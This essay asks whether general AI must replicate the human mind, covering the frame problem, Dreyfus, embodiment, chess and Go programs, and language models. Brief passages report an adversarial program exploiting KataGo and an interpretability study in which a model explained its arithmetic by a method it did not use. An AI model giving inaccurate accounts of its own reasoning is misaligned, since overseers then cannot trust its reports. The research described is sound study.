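Suppose a robot is making tea. It stores its knowledge as a list of sentences: the cup is in the cupboard, the teapot is brown, today is Tuesday. When it takes out the cup, it has to correct the sentence about the cup's location, but it can leave the sentences about the teapot and the date unchanged. If a spoon was standing in the cup, the robot also has to correct any sentence about the spoon's location.

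In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with writing down the effects of actions in formal logic, known as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with an example like this one. Suppose a robot has one rule for what painting does to a thing's colour and another for what moving does to its position. It paints a red chair blue and then carries it into the garden. From these rules it can prove that the chair is in the garden, but not that the chair is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that carrying a chair changes its colour. Programmers can add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but a robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 of these rules.

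Logicians have more or less solved this version of the *frame problem*. Their systems assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does, and they can withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up, such as someone moving the chair into a vat of paint.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought a much deeper problem was how the robot could know which exceptions to look for. A simple robot can check every sentence on its list. One that knew as much as a person would have to check an enormous list each time it moved an arm, so it should check only the relevant sentences. But relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now free to fill, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. Fodor argued that nothing can be ruled out in advance, a difficulty he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".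 For example, the visitor may have mentioned last month that she had to avoid caffeine before a hospital test. That fact would matter most, but a search for facts about crockery would never find it.

One reply is that people don't solve the problem either. They forget the hospital test, and they overlook consequences they had the information to foresee, as beginners at chess do. A machine could use rough rules about how far to search and make mistakes at a human rate. Fodor answered that a limit on the search doesn't determine where to search. He was right, but people also have limited time, and they usually manage. If thinking is a physical process, some physical mechanism picks out relevant facts well enough for everyday life.

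Fodor himself concluded that nobody had a computational account of that mechanism. That was fair in 1983, when he wrote it, but it doesn't imply that only a brain could do the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars in which many specialist processes work in parallel and each responds to whatever is relevant to it, so no central process has to search everything. The process that deals with the visitor's health would react to the word "tea", and its output would then become available to all the others. Shanahan and Baars took this design from a theory of the human brain, but a computer can also run processes in parallel and share their results.

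Training spreads what language models learn over billions of adjustable numbers, so they don't check a list of sentences either. They still make mistakes that look like the frame problem. *ProRAC* (2025) reports tests in which models sometimes lost track of an object's state or overlooked an indirect effect, the kind of error that would leave the spoon in the cupboard. The best model tested was DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since surpassed. The models mostly handle these things correctly, so their mistakes are weak evidence that machines cannot. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) doubted that the philosophers' worries were ever more than superficially connected to the original puzzle in logic.

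### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reached a stronger conclusion than Fodor. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, hoped to give computers common sense by storing a few million facts. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus says he thought the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant. Minsky suggested grouping facts by typical situation, so that a program at a birthday party would consult only its facts about parties. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognize that it was at a party. To do that, it would need another set of relevant facts, then another to select those, and so on without end.

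One of his examples was betting on horses. A gambler normally considers the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. An experienced gambler sees at once that such a fact matters, though no list would have included it.

Dreyfus thought people manage this because they don't select facts from a store. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of the classroom and pays attention to the marks on the blackboard. When the room gets too warm, she opens a window. Long experience of such rooms has changed how they look to her, so the window draws her attention before she has reasoned about it. Dreyfus took this account from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

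What stands out for the teacher depends on her needs, size, ways of moving and culture. Dreyfus concluded that a program would need a model of "a body very much like ours", including our desires, pleasures and pains, before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. He also thought nobody would ever build one. He therefore accepted both premises of the argument from the human mind and is probably its best-known defender.

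The weak point in Dreyfus's argument is the regress. He says learned skill ends it for humans, since the teacher recognizes a stuffy classroom without consulting a description of one. Learning can end it for a machine in the same way. An image-recognition program trained on enough photographs of birthday parties will pick out new ones, although nobody has told it which features are relevant. Dreyfus's objection is very strong against a program that relies on hand-written descriptions. To extend it to all machines, he needed to show that only a creature with our body could acquire the skill.

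### Which of Dreyfus's claims have failed

Dreyfus's reputation has suffered from a claim he didn't make, that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus attacked such predictions in a 1965 report, mentioning that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the leading programs in 1960. Journalists later turned this remark into the claim that damaged his reputation. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found that he had accepted from the start that computers could play chess in principle. He was also right about Simon's deadline. It passed in 1967, when an MIT program beat Dreyfus, but no computer defeated a reigning champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

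But Dreyfus did class chess as "uncomputable" in practice, and he was wrong. As Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning, a computer might search every possible continuation, but Claude Shannon had estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games. Or there might be a shortcut like the one for nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from any one row and whoever takes the last match wins.

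Suppose a game of Nim has rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches. In binary these are 011, 100 and 101. The left and right columns each contain two 1s, while the middle column contains one. Taking two matches from the row of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, so every column has an even number of 1s. A player who leaves every column even on every turn is certain to win. A computer called Nimrod played this way in 1951, without looking ahead, and few people would recognize its method as thinking about the game.

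Chess has no known shortcut of this kind, so programmers had to use rules of thumb to ignore bad moves, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn. Dreyfus pointed out that these rules have exceptions, and that experts know when to break them but can't explain how they know. He concluded that programmers could never write this knowledge down.

Deep Blue held records of 700,000 grandmaster games, and in some positions it played a move that had often led to victory. Martin and Williams call these records a sediment of human intelligence, because the program could use the experts' judgement though no expert had stated a rule. They see an affinity with recent language models, which also depend on a vast record of what people have done. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and it beat one of the strongest existing programs. So human judgement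 had been useful in computer chess but wasn't necessary.

Dreyfus was right about hand-coded common sense. The Cyc project has tried to enter millions of everyday facts into a database by hand. Dreyfus observed that such a system takes longer to find what it needs as it learns more, whereas people usually get quicker. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, calls the criticism "essentially spot on", since researchers have largely abandoned these methods. (The failure says little about neural networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, treated manipulating symbols and modelling the brain as rival programmes, and it was the first that had dominated AI.)

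The claim that a machine needs a model of a human body has fared worse. A current language model can explain why a racehorse's allergy to goldenrod might matter, even though it has no body and no programmer gave it a rule about goldenrod. Dreyfus could fairly have answered that the model learned this from text by people who do have bodies. That would preserve his view that our sense of relevance comes from human life, but it wouldn't show that a machine needs a model of a human body, because a machine can learn much of that sense from text.

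Some of Dreyfus's other claims are difficult to test. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid looked at systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and judged that these systems had not completely disproved his claims about common sense and about ethical and moral reasoning. One reason they give is that a medical program may reach the right ethical decision only by applying what experts supplied, without really reasoning morally. Improving the program's decisions could not answer this objection. Schuering and Schmid also mention that some psychologists suspect people do much the same.

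### Bodies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also thought that AI had neglected the body, and in 1986 he described robots that kept no internal description of their surroundings and continually checked their sensors instead. A tea-making robot built this way could look at the spoon instead of updating a sentence about it.

Dreyfus admired Brooks's approach but thought it avoided the frame problem instead of solving it. Brooks's robots responded to a few fixed features of their environment, as ants do, and never had to work out that something new had become relevant. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later planned a humanoid robot called Cog that would have speech and hand–eye coordination. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and according to Dreyfus it had achieved none of its goals. Brooks wondered whether researchers were missing some fundamental feature of living systems.

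The enactivists Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch made a bolder claim about the body in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that perceiving is a kind of doing, in which a creature's own movements help determine what there is for it to perceive. On this view, the creature doesn't build a picture of a ready-made world. They drew on a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For a few hours a day, one kitten walked around inside a striped drum, pulling the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight and to avoid a steep drop, but the passenger did not.

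The experiment shows that kittens learn to see by moving, at least in some respects, but not that every learner must. Evidence from people suggests that thought can develop with far less movement than usual. Spinal muscular atrophy weakens the muscles from early in life, and some children who have it never walk. A study by Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) found that 96 children and adolescents with the condition had about the same intelligence scores as healthy children. They could still see, hear, feel and talk to people, so they had bodies in every sense that matters to an enactivist. But much of what a typical body does seems unnecessary for intelligence.

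The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that human intelligence seems to be a tightly integrated system of emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. She doubts that the intellectual part can be separated from the rest. If she is right, definitions that limit AGI to "cognitive" tasks may rely on a boundary that doesn't exist. Designing a kitchen, for instance, is a cognitive task, but it uses knowledge of how far people can reach and what they drop.

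Her point is about people, though, and a machine might have some human abilities without the others. Language models can already write legal arguments but can't pick up a cup, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Topper asks why the signals from a body in three-dimensional space should be a privileged source of data, and *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) suggests that a system could learn what is relevant by acting in an abstract environment and getting feedback. On this view, a system needs an environment that responds to its actions. That rules out a learner that only reads, but not the many possible machines that have nothing like a human body.

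A machine that has to make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen needs a body, or something to control, because the task is physical, not because of the nature of intelligence. The body needn't resemble a human one and could have wheels and three arms.

### Living things and their goals

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) go further than any of these. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, they argue from biology that no system that runs algorithms can be an AGI, whether or not it has a body. They begin with *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that a creature's surroundings present to it, given its goals. Their example is an engine block, which can also serve as a tractor's frame, a paperweight or a wine rack, and someone could crack coconuts on its corners.

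They argue as follows:

1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things, which people do whenever they improvise.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, and nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper doesn't tell you that it opens coconuts.
3. An algorithm works deductively, within categories that its designers supplied openly or built in by their choice of data and training method.
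4. So an algorithm can only rearrange what was already there, and it cannot find a new use.

In their view, organisms escape this limit because they continually make and repair themselves, so some things are good or bad for them and they have goals of their own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

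Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and whose only tool is an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might discover that the block is hard and sharp. They ask how it would know that these properties matter but a shift to the left does not. Opening the coconut may take several steps, and if none of them looks like progress until the last one works, the robot can succeed only by luck.

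The problem with the argument is the step from line 2 to line 4. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, yet a short set of grammatical rules can generate any number of them. Similarly, a robot doesn't need a list of uses. Given the shapes, weights and hardness of the things around it and a way to predict what happens when they collide, it can simulate many actions and find which would open the coconut. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce the use from the facts that the engine block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovery, because the answer was implicit in those facts. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block usually knows those facts too. Roli and colleagues would say that her insight isn't a deduction, but the argument was supposed to prove that.

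A 2019 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI illustrates the disagreement. Simulated characters played hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and seekers earned them for spotting hiders. Over millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The researchers had not known that their simulation allowed this. The characters received no reward for moving a ramp or climbing onto a box, so they had found strategies of several steps that brought a reward only at the end.

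Roli and colleagues would reply that the simulation's physics allowed box-riding from the beginning. It did, just as real physics always allowed coconut-cracking.

They discuss several objections, including that it might be impossible to tell by observation whether something is a real goal-setting organism or an algorithm imitating one. They answer that their account of organisms explains more, including how living things repair themselves. This could be a good reason for a biologist to adopt the account, but it doesn't help predict what machines will be able to do. They also say it may be possible to build algorithmic systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". Such a system might already qualify as AGI under most definitions in use.

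Roli and colleagues say that an AI's actions don't come from the history of its internal organization. A participant in the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies more bluntly that language models have plenty of such history, in the gigabytes of numbers that training has shaped. This answers the point about history, but not the claim that a system has to maintain itself before anything can matter to it.

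Even if that claim is correct, it supports the necessity premise less than it seems to. Roli and colleagues attribute basic agency to every organism, including bacteria, and suggest that robots made from living cells might get around the limit. A machine would then need to be alive in their sense, but it wouldn't need a human mind. It is also unclear how much an AGI needs goals that are ultimately its own. An accountant gets her main goal from her employer and decides for herself how to reach it. OpenAI's definition, which includes autonomy at valuable work, seems to require only that kind of autonomy.

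### Conscious experience

In *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) thinks that a machine without *qualitative states*, such as hunger, joy or the sensation of touch, will lack the self-directed problem-solving that AGI is supposed to have. He argues that in humans these states connect thoughts to the world, which gives the thoughts their meaning. They also give a person an inner point of view from which to control her actions, so that the actions are really hers. Kyambadde believes that people have been encouraged to treat feelings as superfluous to intelligence by characters like Tik-Tok, a clockwork man in L. Frank Baum's Oz books who thinks, speaks and acts but has no feelings.

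Kyambadde's proposed remedy weakens the case for requiring experience. He derives two design principles from the two jobs and describes a computational model that follows them. He allows that human feelings may depend on brain chemistry, so a Tik-Tok would probably never have them, but he thinks a machine could have other states that do the same work. Hunger makes a person look for food before she collapses, and a battery gauge can make a robot look for a socket whether or not the robot feels anything. His argument is therefore about functions, and he is optimistic that engineers can reproduce them.

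Someone could still hold that the functions don't work without the feeling. The best evidence I can offer for them comes from blindsight.

Some people with damage to the main visual area of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can guess where a light is in that region far more accurately than chance. They rarely act on this information unprompted. Ned Block noted that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind region. In people, using information flexibly and without prompting seems to go together with awareness.

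Awareness may simply be the wide availability of information within the brain, roughly as in the theory that Shanahan and Baars applied to the frame problem. In that case, a machine with the same kind of availability would be conscious, and consciousness would not be a separate obstacle. If awareness is something more, blindsight doesn't show that intelligence depends on the extra ingredient, because people with blindsight have lost the availability as well. Roli and colleagues don't rely on consciousness, and they say explicitly that the kind of choice they attribute to organisms doesn't imply it.

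### Building in human-like concepts

Some cognitive scientists give a more practical reason to imitate people, which is that people learn a lot from little experience. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman discuss the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's neural network scored less than a tenth as much on Frostbite as a professional player, though it had trained on about 924 hours of play and the professional had practised for about two.

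Lake and colleagues think people do better than the network because they already understand objects, other agents, and cause and effect. A newcomer to Frostbite sees a bear and assumes it is dangerous. She can also change her goal at once and try to get the lowest possible score, whereas the network would need retraining. The researchers recommend giving machines similar starting concepts and the ability to build causal models, which represent what causes what and so let a learner predict the result of an action it has never tried.

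An earlier program by Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) shows what this approach can achieve. It treated a handwritten character as a sequence of pen strokes, much as a writer would. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it had to pick out another example from 20 characters in the same alphabet. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 13.5 per cent for an ordinary image-recognition neural network.

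Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols, built-in knowledge and models of how the world works. But in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he said that machines don't need to replicate the human mind literally, because it makes so many errors. He wants engineers to borrow the mechanisms behind human strengths in areas such as language and common sense. One can accept this advice about where to look for ideas and still reject the premise that general intelligence requires replicating the human mind.

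In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back. Each time, search and learning, which are general methods that make use of growing computing power, overtook the systems built on human knowledge. His examples are persuasive, but they come from fields where researchers could get a great deal of data or unlimited practice games, which isn't possible for a task like running a hospital.

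Lake himself later produced evidence that a system can acquire a human-like ability without having it built in. He and Marco Baroni (2023) studied how people combine newly learned words. If "dax" means a red dot, "wif" a green dot and "dax fep" three red dots, people infer that "wif fep" means three green dots. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that neural networks could not account for this kind of thinking unless they implemented a symbol system. Lake and Baroni trained a standard type of neural network on many small puzzles like this one, giving the words new meanings each time, and it matched people's performance. They had not built any rule for combining words into the network, though they had designed the training to encourage the ability and the puzzles were very simple.

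So an AGI probably does need causal understanding and the ability to recombine what it knows, and on Chollet's definition it must also learn quickly. The evidence shows that building in these abilities as people have them can work well and sometimes costs far less. That may matter a great deal to an engineer with a limited budget, but it isn't the only way to give an AGI these abilities.

### The aeroplane

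People who deny that general intelligence requires a mind like ours often point to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. Fredkin's remark about feathers is a version of this argument. Before 1903, animals were the only heavier-than-air things that could fly under their own power for long, so someone might have concluded that flight required muscles and feathers. A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward. George Cayley saw around 1799 that a machine could separate these jobs, using a fixed wing for lift and something else for thrust.

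Early aircraft engineers learned from birds. Otto Lilienthal measured birds' wings and used their curved cross-section in his gliders. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards kept their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wright brothers built a wing that twisted. They copied the curve and the twist but left out the flapping. The equivalent question for AI is which features of human thought matter to intelligence as the curve of the wing matters to flight. Engineers could answer the question for flight by measuring what each feature contributed, so they didn't have to rely on argument alone.

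They had a formula to help them:

L = k × S × V² × C

- L is the lift in pounds.
- k is a constant for the pressure of air.
- S is the area of the wings in square feet.
- V is the speed through the air in miles per hour.
- C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane had about 510 square feet of wing and weighed roughly 750 pounds with its pilot. With a pressure coefficient k of 0.0033, a lift coefficient C of 0.5 and a speed of 30 miles per hour, the formula gives 757 pounds of lift, just enough to fly. The accepted value of k had been 0.005, which would have given about 1,150 pounds. The Wrights found the error when their gliders produced too little lift, and they used a small wind tunnel to compare around 200 wing shapes.

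Researchers have no comparable formula for predicting the breadth of a system's abilities from its size, design and training, so they cannot calculate in advance whether a particular machine will be generally intelligent. The test of success is also less clear than it is for flight. People can agree that an aeroplane is flying without agreeing on a theory of flight, but they reached several incompatible verdicts on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI when it launched.

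The Wrights didn't have a full theory of lift either, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Physicists worked out why wings generate the lift they do mostly in the two decades after 1902. The brothers had a rough formula, careful measurements and a machine they could rebuild after a crash. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position, though they can measure particular skills much better than generality.

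The aeroplane is also a favourable example, because people remember it for having worked. Chemists found another way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, as some bacteria do, but the industrial process needs high pressure and temperatures of around 400 to 500 degrees Celsius, while the bacteria work in ordinary soil. Engineers have found no second way to achieve some other abilities. For example, bacteria make complete copies of themselves from simple chemicals, and nobody has yet built a machine that can.

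## How current AI systems work, and how far they resemble people

Over about twenty years, programmers of chess and Go systems left out features of human thought and checked whether the systems still worked, much as aircraft designers had done with features of birds.

### Chess and Go

Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by search. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, following long sequences of moves and replies. It scored the position at the end of each sequence with a formula that combined about 8,000 features, such as how exposed each king was. People don't play this way. In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong players to think aloud and found that even grandmasters considered only dozens of positions before choosing a move. Deep Blue still depended heavily on human judgment, because its programmers and the grandmasters who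 advised them chose the features and adjusted how much each one counted.

This approach worked poorly for Go, because a player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead. The company trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the next move 57 per cent of the time. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself, and AlphaGo combined the network's evaluations with a search. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

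In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started with only the rules of Go and played against itself, at first randomly. Its neural network was trained to predict the moves its search selected and the winner of each game. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. That network predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, simple chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

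Programs like this can also have a weakness that no strong human player shares. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program that had learned mostly from self-play, and the opponent won more than 97 per cent of their games. It captured large rings of KataGo's stones, a danger that KataGo badly misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games.

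A machine can surpass every human player at Go without replicating human thought processes or learning from human examples. But Go allows almost unlimited practice with a clear result each time, unlike most human work.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *bitter lesson*, that general methods eventually overtake those that build in human knowledge, depends on how fast computing power grows. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows a little less than threefold during a three-year project, so a researcher may get better results by adding expert knowledge. Over 20 years it grows about a thousandfold, and a method that can use all of it will overtake one that depends on expert knowledge.

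Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them and instead build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. He therefore accepted something close to the difficulty premise, but treated it as a reason to build in those methods rather than descriptions of the mind.

Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that AI still relied on human knowledge and that engineers had moved their ingenuity from writing rules to designing the systems that learn. Image-recognition networks, one of Sutton's examples, worked well partly because their designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose the network's design, collect the data and label it.

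Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google (2020) trained a network with much less built-in knowledge about pictures than a conventional one. With about 1.3 million training images, it did a few percentage points worse than a conventional network of similar size, but with 300 million it did better. Built-in knowledge made up for a shortage of data, but was no longer an advantage once there was enough.

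The same thing happened with language. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* points out that researchers once engineered separate solutions to narrow problems, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Now they get better results by training a system on almost everything and then adapting it to the narrow problem. The essay attributes this to the variety of the training data, and describes a controlled experiment by Raventós and Paul that shows the effect. They trained models of the same design on different numbers of small prediction tasks. Models trained on few tasks treated every new task as one they had already seen. Above a certain number of training tasks, the models' behaviour changed fairly abruptly, and they handled unfamiliar tasks almost as well as possible.

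Brooks is right that people still do a great deal of the work, and Roitblat's "anthropogenic debt" is a similar complaint. But a system can depend on human engineers without resembling a human mind, just as the Wright brothers designed every part of their aeroplane and it still didn't work like a person.

### Learning from what people wrote

Language models fall between AlphaGo Zero, which learned nothing from people, and a whole brain emulation, which would copy a person directly. During pretraining they learn from what people have produced, but their developers don't examine or copy those people's minds.

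A weakness of pretraining is that it favours the likely continuation of a text, whether or not it is true. For example, Turing's paper gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621, so a model that has learned to continue the paper accurately should produce the same wrong total.

Even so, predicting a sequence well may require representing what the sequence is about. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time. The researchers could work out the state of the board from the network's internal activity with an error rate of about 2 per cent, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the predicted moves changed to match.

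Human Othello players also keep track of the board, but the network didn't learn this from them. Its training games came from a program that chose legal moves at random. The network tracked the board because legal moves depend on it. Some resemblances between people and machines will arise in this way, because solving a problem requires the same thing of both.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, contrasted language models with animals in his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has already set up most of the relevant machinery in its brain. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they use pretraining on human documents as a crude substitute. Karpathy called these systems "ghosts" because they are a kind of statistical summary of what people have written and did not begin as animals with bodies to keep alive.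 He thought that ghosts might become more like animals as developers improved them, or might continue to diverge from animals and still be very useful, as aeroplanes are despite being unlike birds.

Karpathy was responding to Sutton, who had told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel the previous month that language models were a poor route to intelligence. Sutton made several connected objections:

- A language model learns what a person would say in a situation. It doesn't learn what would actually happen if it did something.
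- It has no goal in the outside world, so nothing tells it that one reply was better than another.
- It doesn't go on learning from experience after its developers release it, as every animal does.

Sutton expects the bitter lesson to apply to language models too, because they rely on human knowledge and he thinks a system that learns from its own experience will overtake them. He also said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a person. His view is a weak form of the claim that AGI requires replicating the human mind, since he thinks an AGI must learn from experience as people do, but squirrels do that too.

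Reinforcement learning answers part of this by supplying a goal and a result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a pretrained model it had rewarded for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics, without showing it human examples of how to reason through them. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. It began to write longer solutions and check its own steps, and it sometimes switched languages midway, which made its reasoning hard to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that also combines pretraining with reinforcement learning.

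AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but R1-Zero's developers started from a model that had already been trained on a large part of the internet. Nobody has yet produced a comparably broad system without human data. This may be because general ability in the human world depends on human data, or only because starting with it is much easier. The evidence so far doesn't show which. Even if human data turned out to be essential, human-like processes would not have to be, just as a foreigner can learn a country's laws from its statute book without thinking like its legislators.

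Sutton's point about continued learning has held up better, since models still lack lasting memory and developers mostly make up for this by having them keep notes.

AI systems also learn from far more data than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model (2024) on about 15 trillion fragments of words, or roughly 100,000 times as much language. A researcher who studies human vision, commenting on *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, infers from such gaps that the networks lack innate structure that people have. He calls them "amazing engineering artefacts that work differently than humans". The gap is a strong reason to doubt that the networks learn as children do, but needing so much data limits what they can achieve only where data are scarce.

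### Building what nobody understands

Engineers have often built things before understanding them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines in 1824. The blogger who argued that people cannot build what they do not understand might have been thinking of a sentence the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman meant that understanding something includes being able to make it, which doesn't imply that making something requires understanding it.

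With neural networks, the gap between building and understanding is part of the method. Consider a machine with two adjustable numbers, or *weights*, that tries to learn what a plus sign means. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and calculates

prediction = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

Both weights start at zero. After each example, the machine adds to each weight 0.1 × (correct answer − prediction) × that weight's input. If the prediction was too low, the weights go up, and a weight with a larger input changes more.

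| Example | Prediction | Correct answer | w₁ afterwards | w₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 + 1 | 1.20 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 1 + 2 | 2.22 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 2 + 1 | 2.41 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

With more examples, both weights approach 1, and the machine can then add any two numbers. The programmer supplied some correct answers and a rule for reducing errors, but no instructions for adding.

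In this example, it is easy to see what the machine has learned, because two weights of 1 mean "add the two inputs". A large language model has billions or trillions of weights, which its developers adjust by a more elaborate version of the same rule. They understand the rule and the layout of the network, but they mostly cannot explain from the finished weights why the model gave a particular answer.

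So the general claim is false, but a lack of understanding could slow AGI down without preventing it. People who don't understand a system have trouble predicting what it will do next or where it will fail. They also need some way to recognize success, since the machine above would have learned nothing without the column of correct answers. Success is easy to recognize in arithmetic but much harder in political judgement, and an AGI is supposed to be good at things like that too.

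### How a model adds 36 and 59

Developers don't choose the processes inside a language model, so researchers have to discover them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, which cannot explain themselves either.

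Researchers can also look inside a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network, broke the substitute's activity down into interpretable features, and traced which features led to a given answer. They then altered those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as they expected.

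In one example, a model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the total at around 92. The other handled only the last digits, and had in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, the two results together give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had found the answer. It described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens. The model had learned to explain a different method from the one it used, presumably because its training text was full of schoolbook explanations.

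One language model does arithmetic by combining a rough estimate with the last digit. This is good evidence that a system can match a human ability by a different process, even though it learned from human text. However, someone doing mental arithmetic might use the same process. The evidence also comes from only one model, since superseded, and Anthropic said that its method for studying the model gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

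People, like AI systems, can give a plausible but false account of how they reached an answer. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice.

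The example also shows why making the same error is weak evidence of using the same method. A schoolchild who forgets to carry would say that 36 + 59 is 85. A model that combined the right last digit with an estimate about ten too low would also give 85. A psychologist who saw only the answers might conclude that both had forgotten to carry the 1.

### Uneven abilities

Newer language models still have a mixture of strengths and weaknesses very unlike a person's. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as 97.6 per cent. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot, and GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, with partial credit.

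Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how nine models performed when they wrote code to direct a robot. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks before being tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a score of 71.0, and it played a toy piano, used an abacus and handled a conveyor belt without a failure. But none of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. They had persistent trouble grasping things, and every model that got a box onto a shelf squeezed it between the robot's palms.

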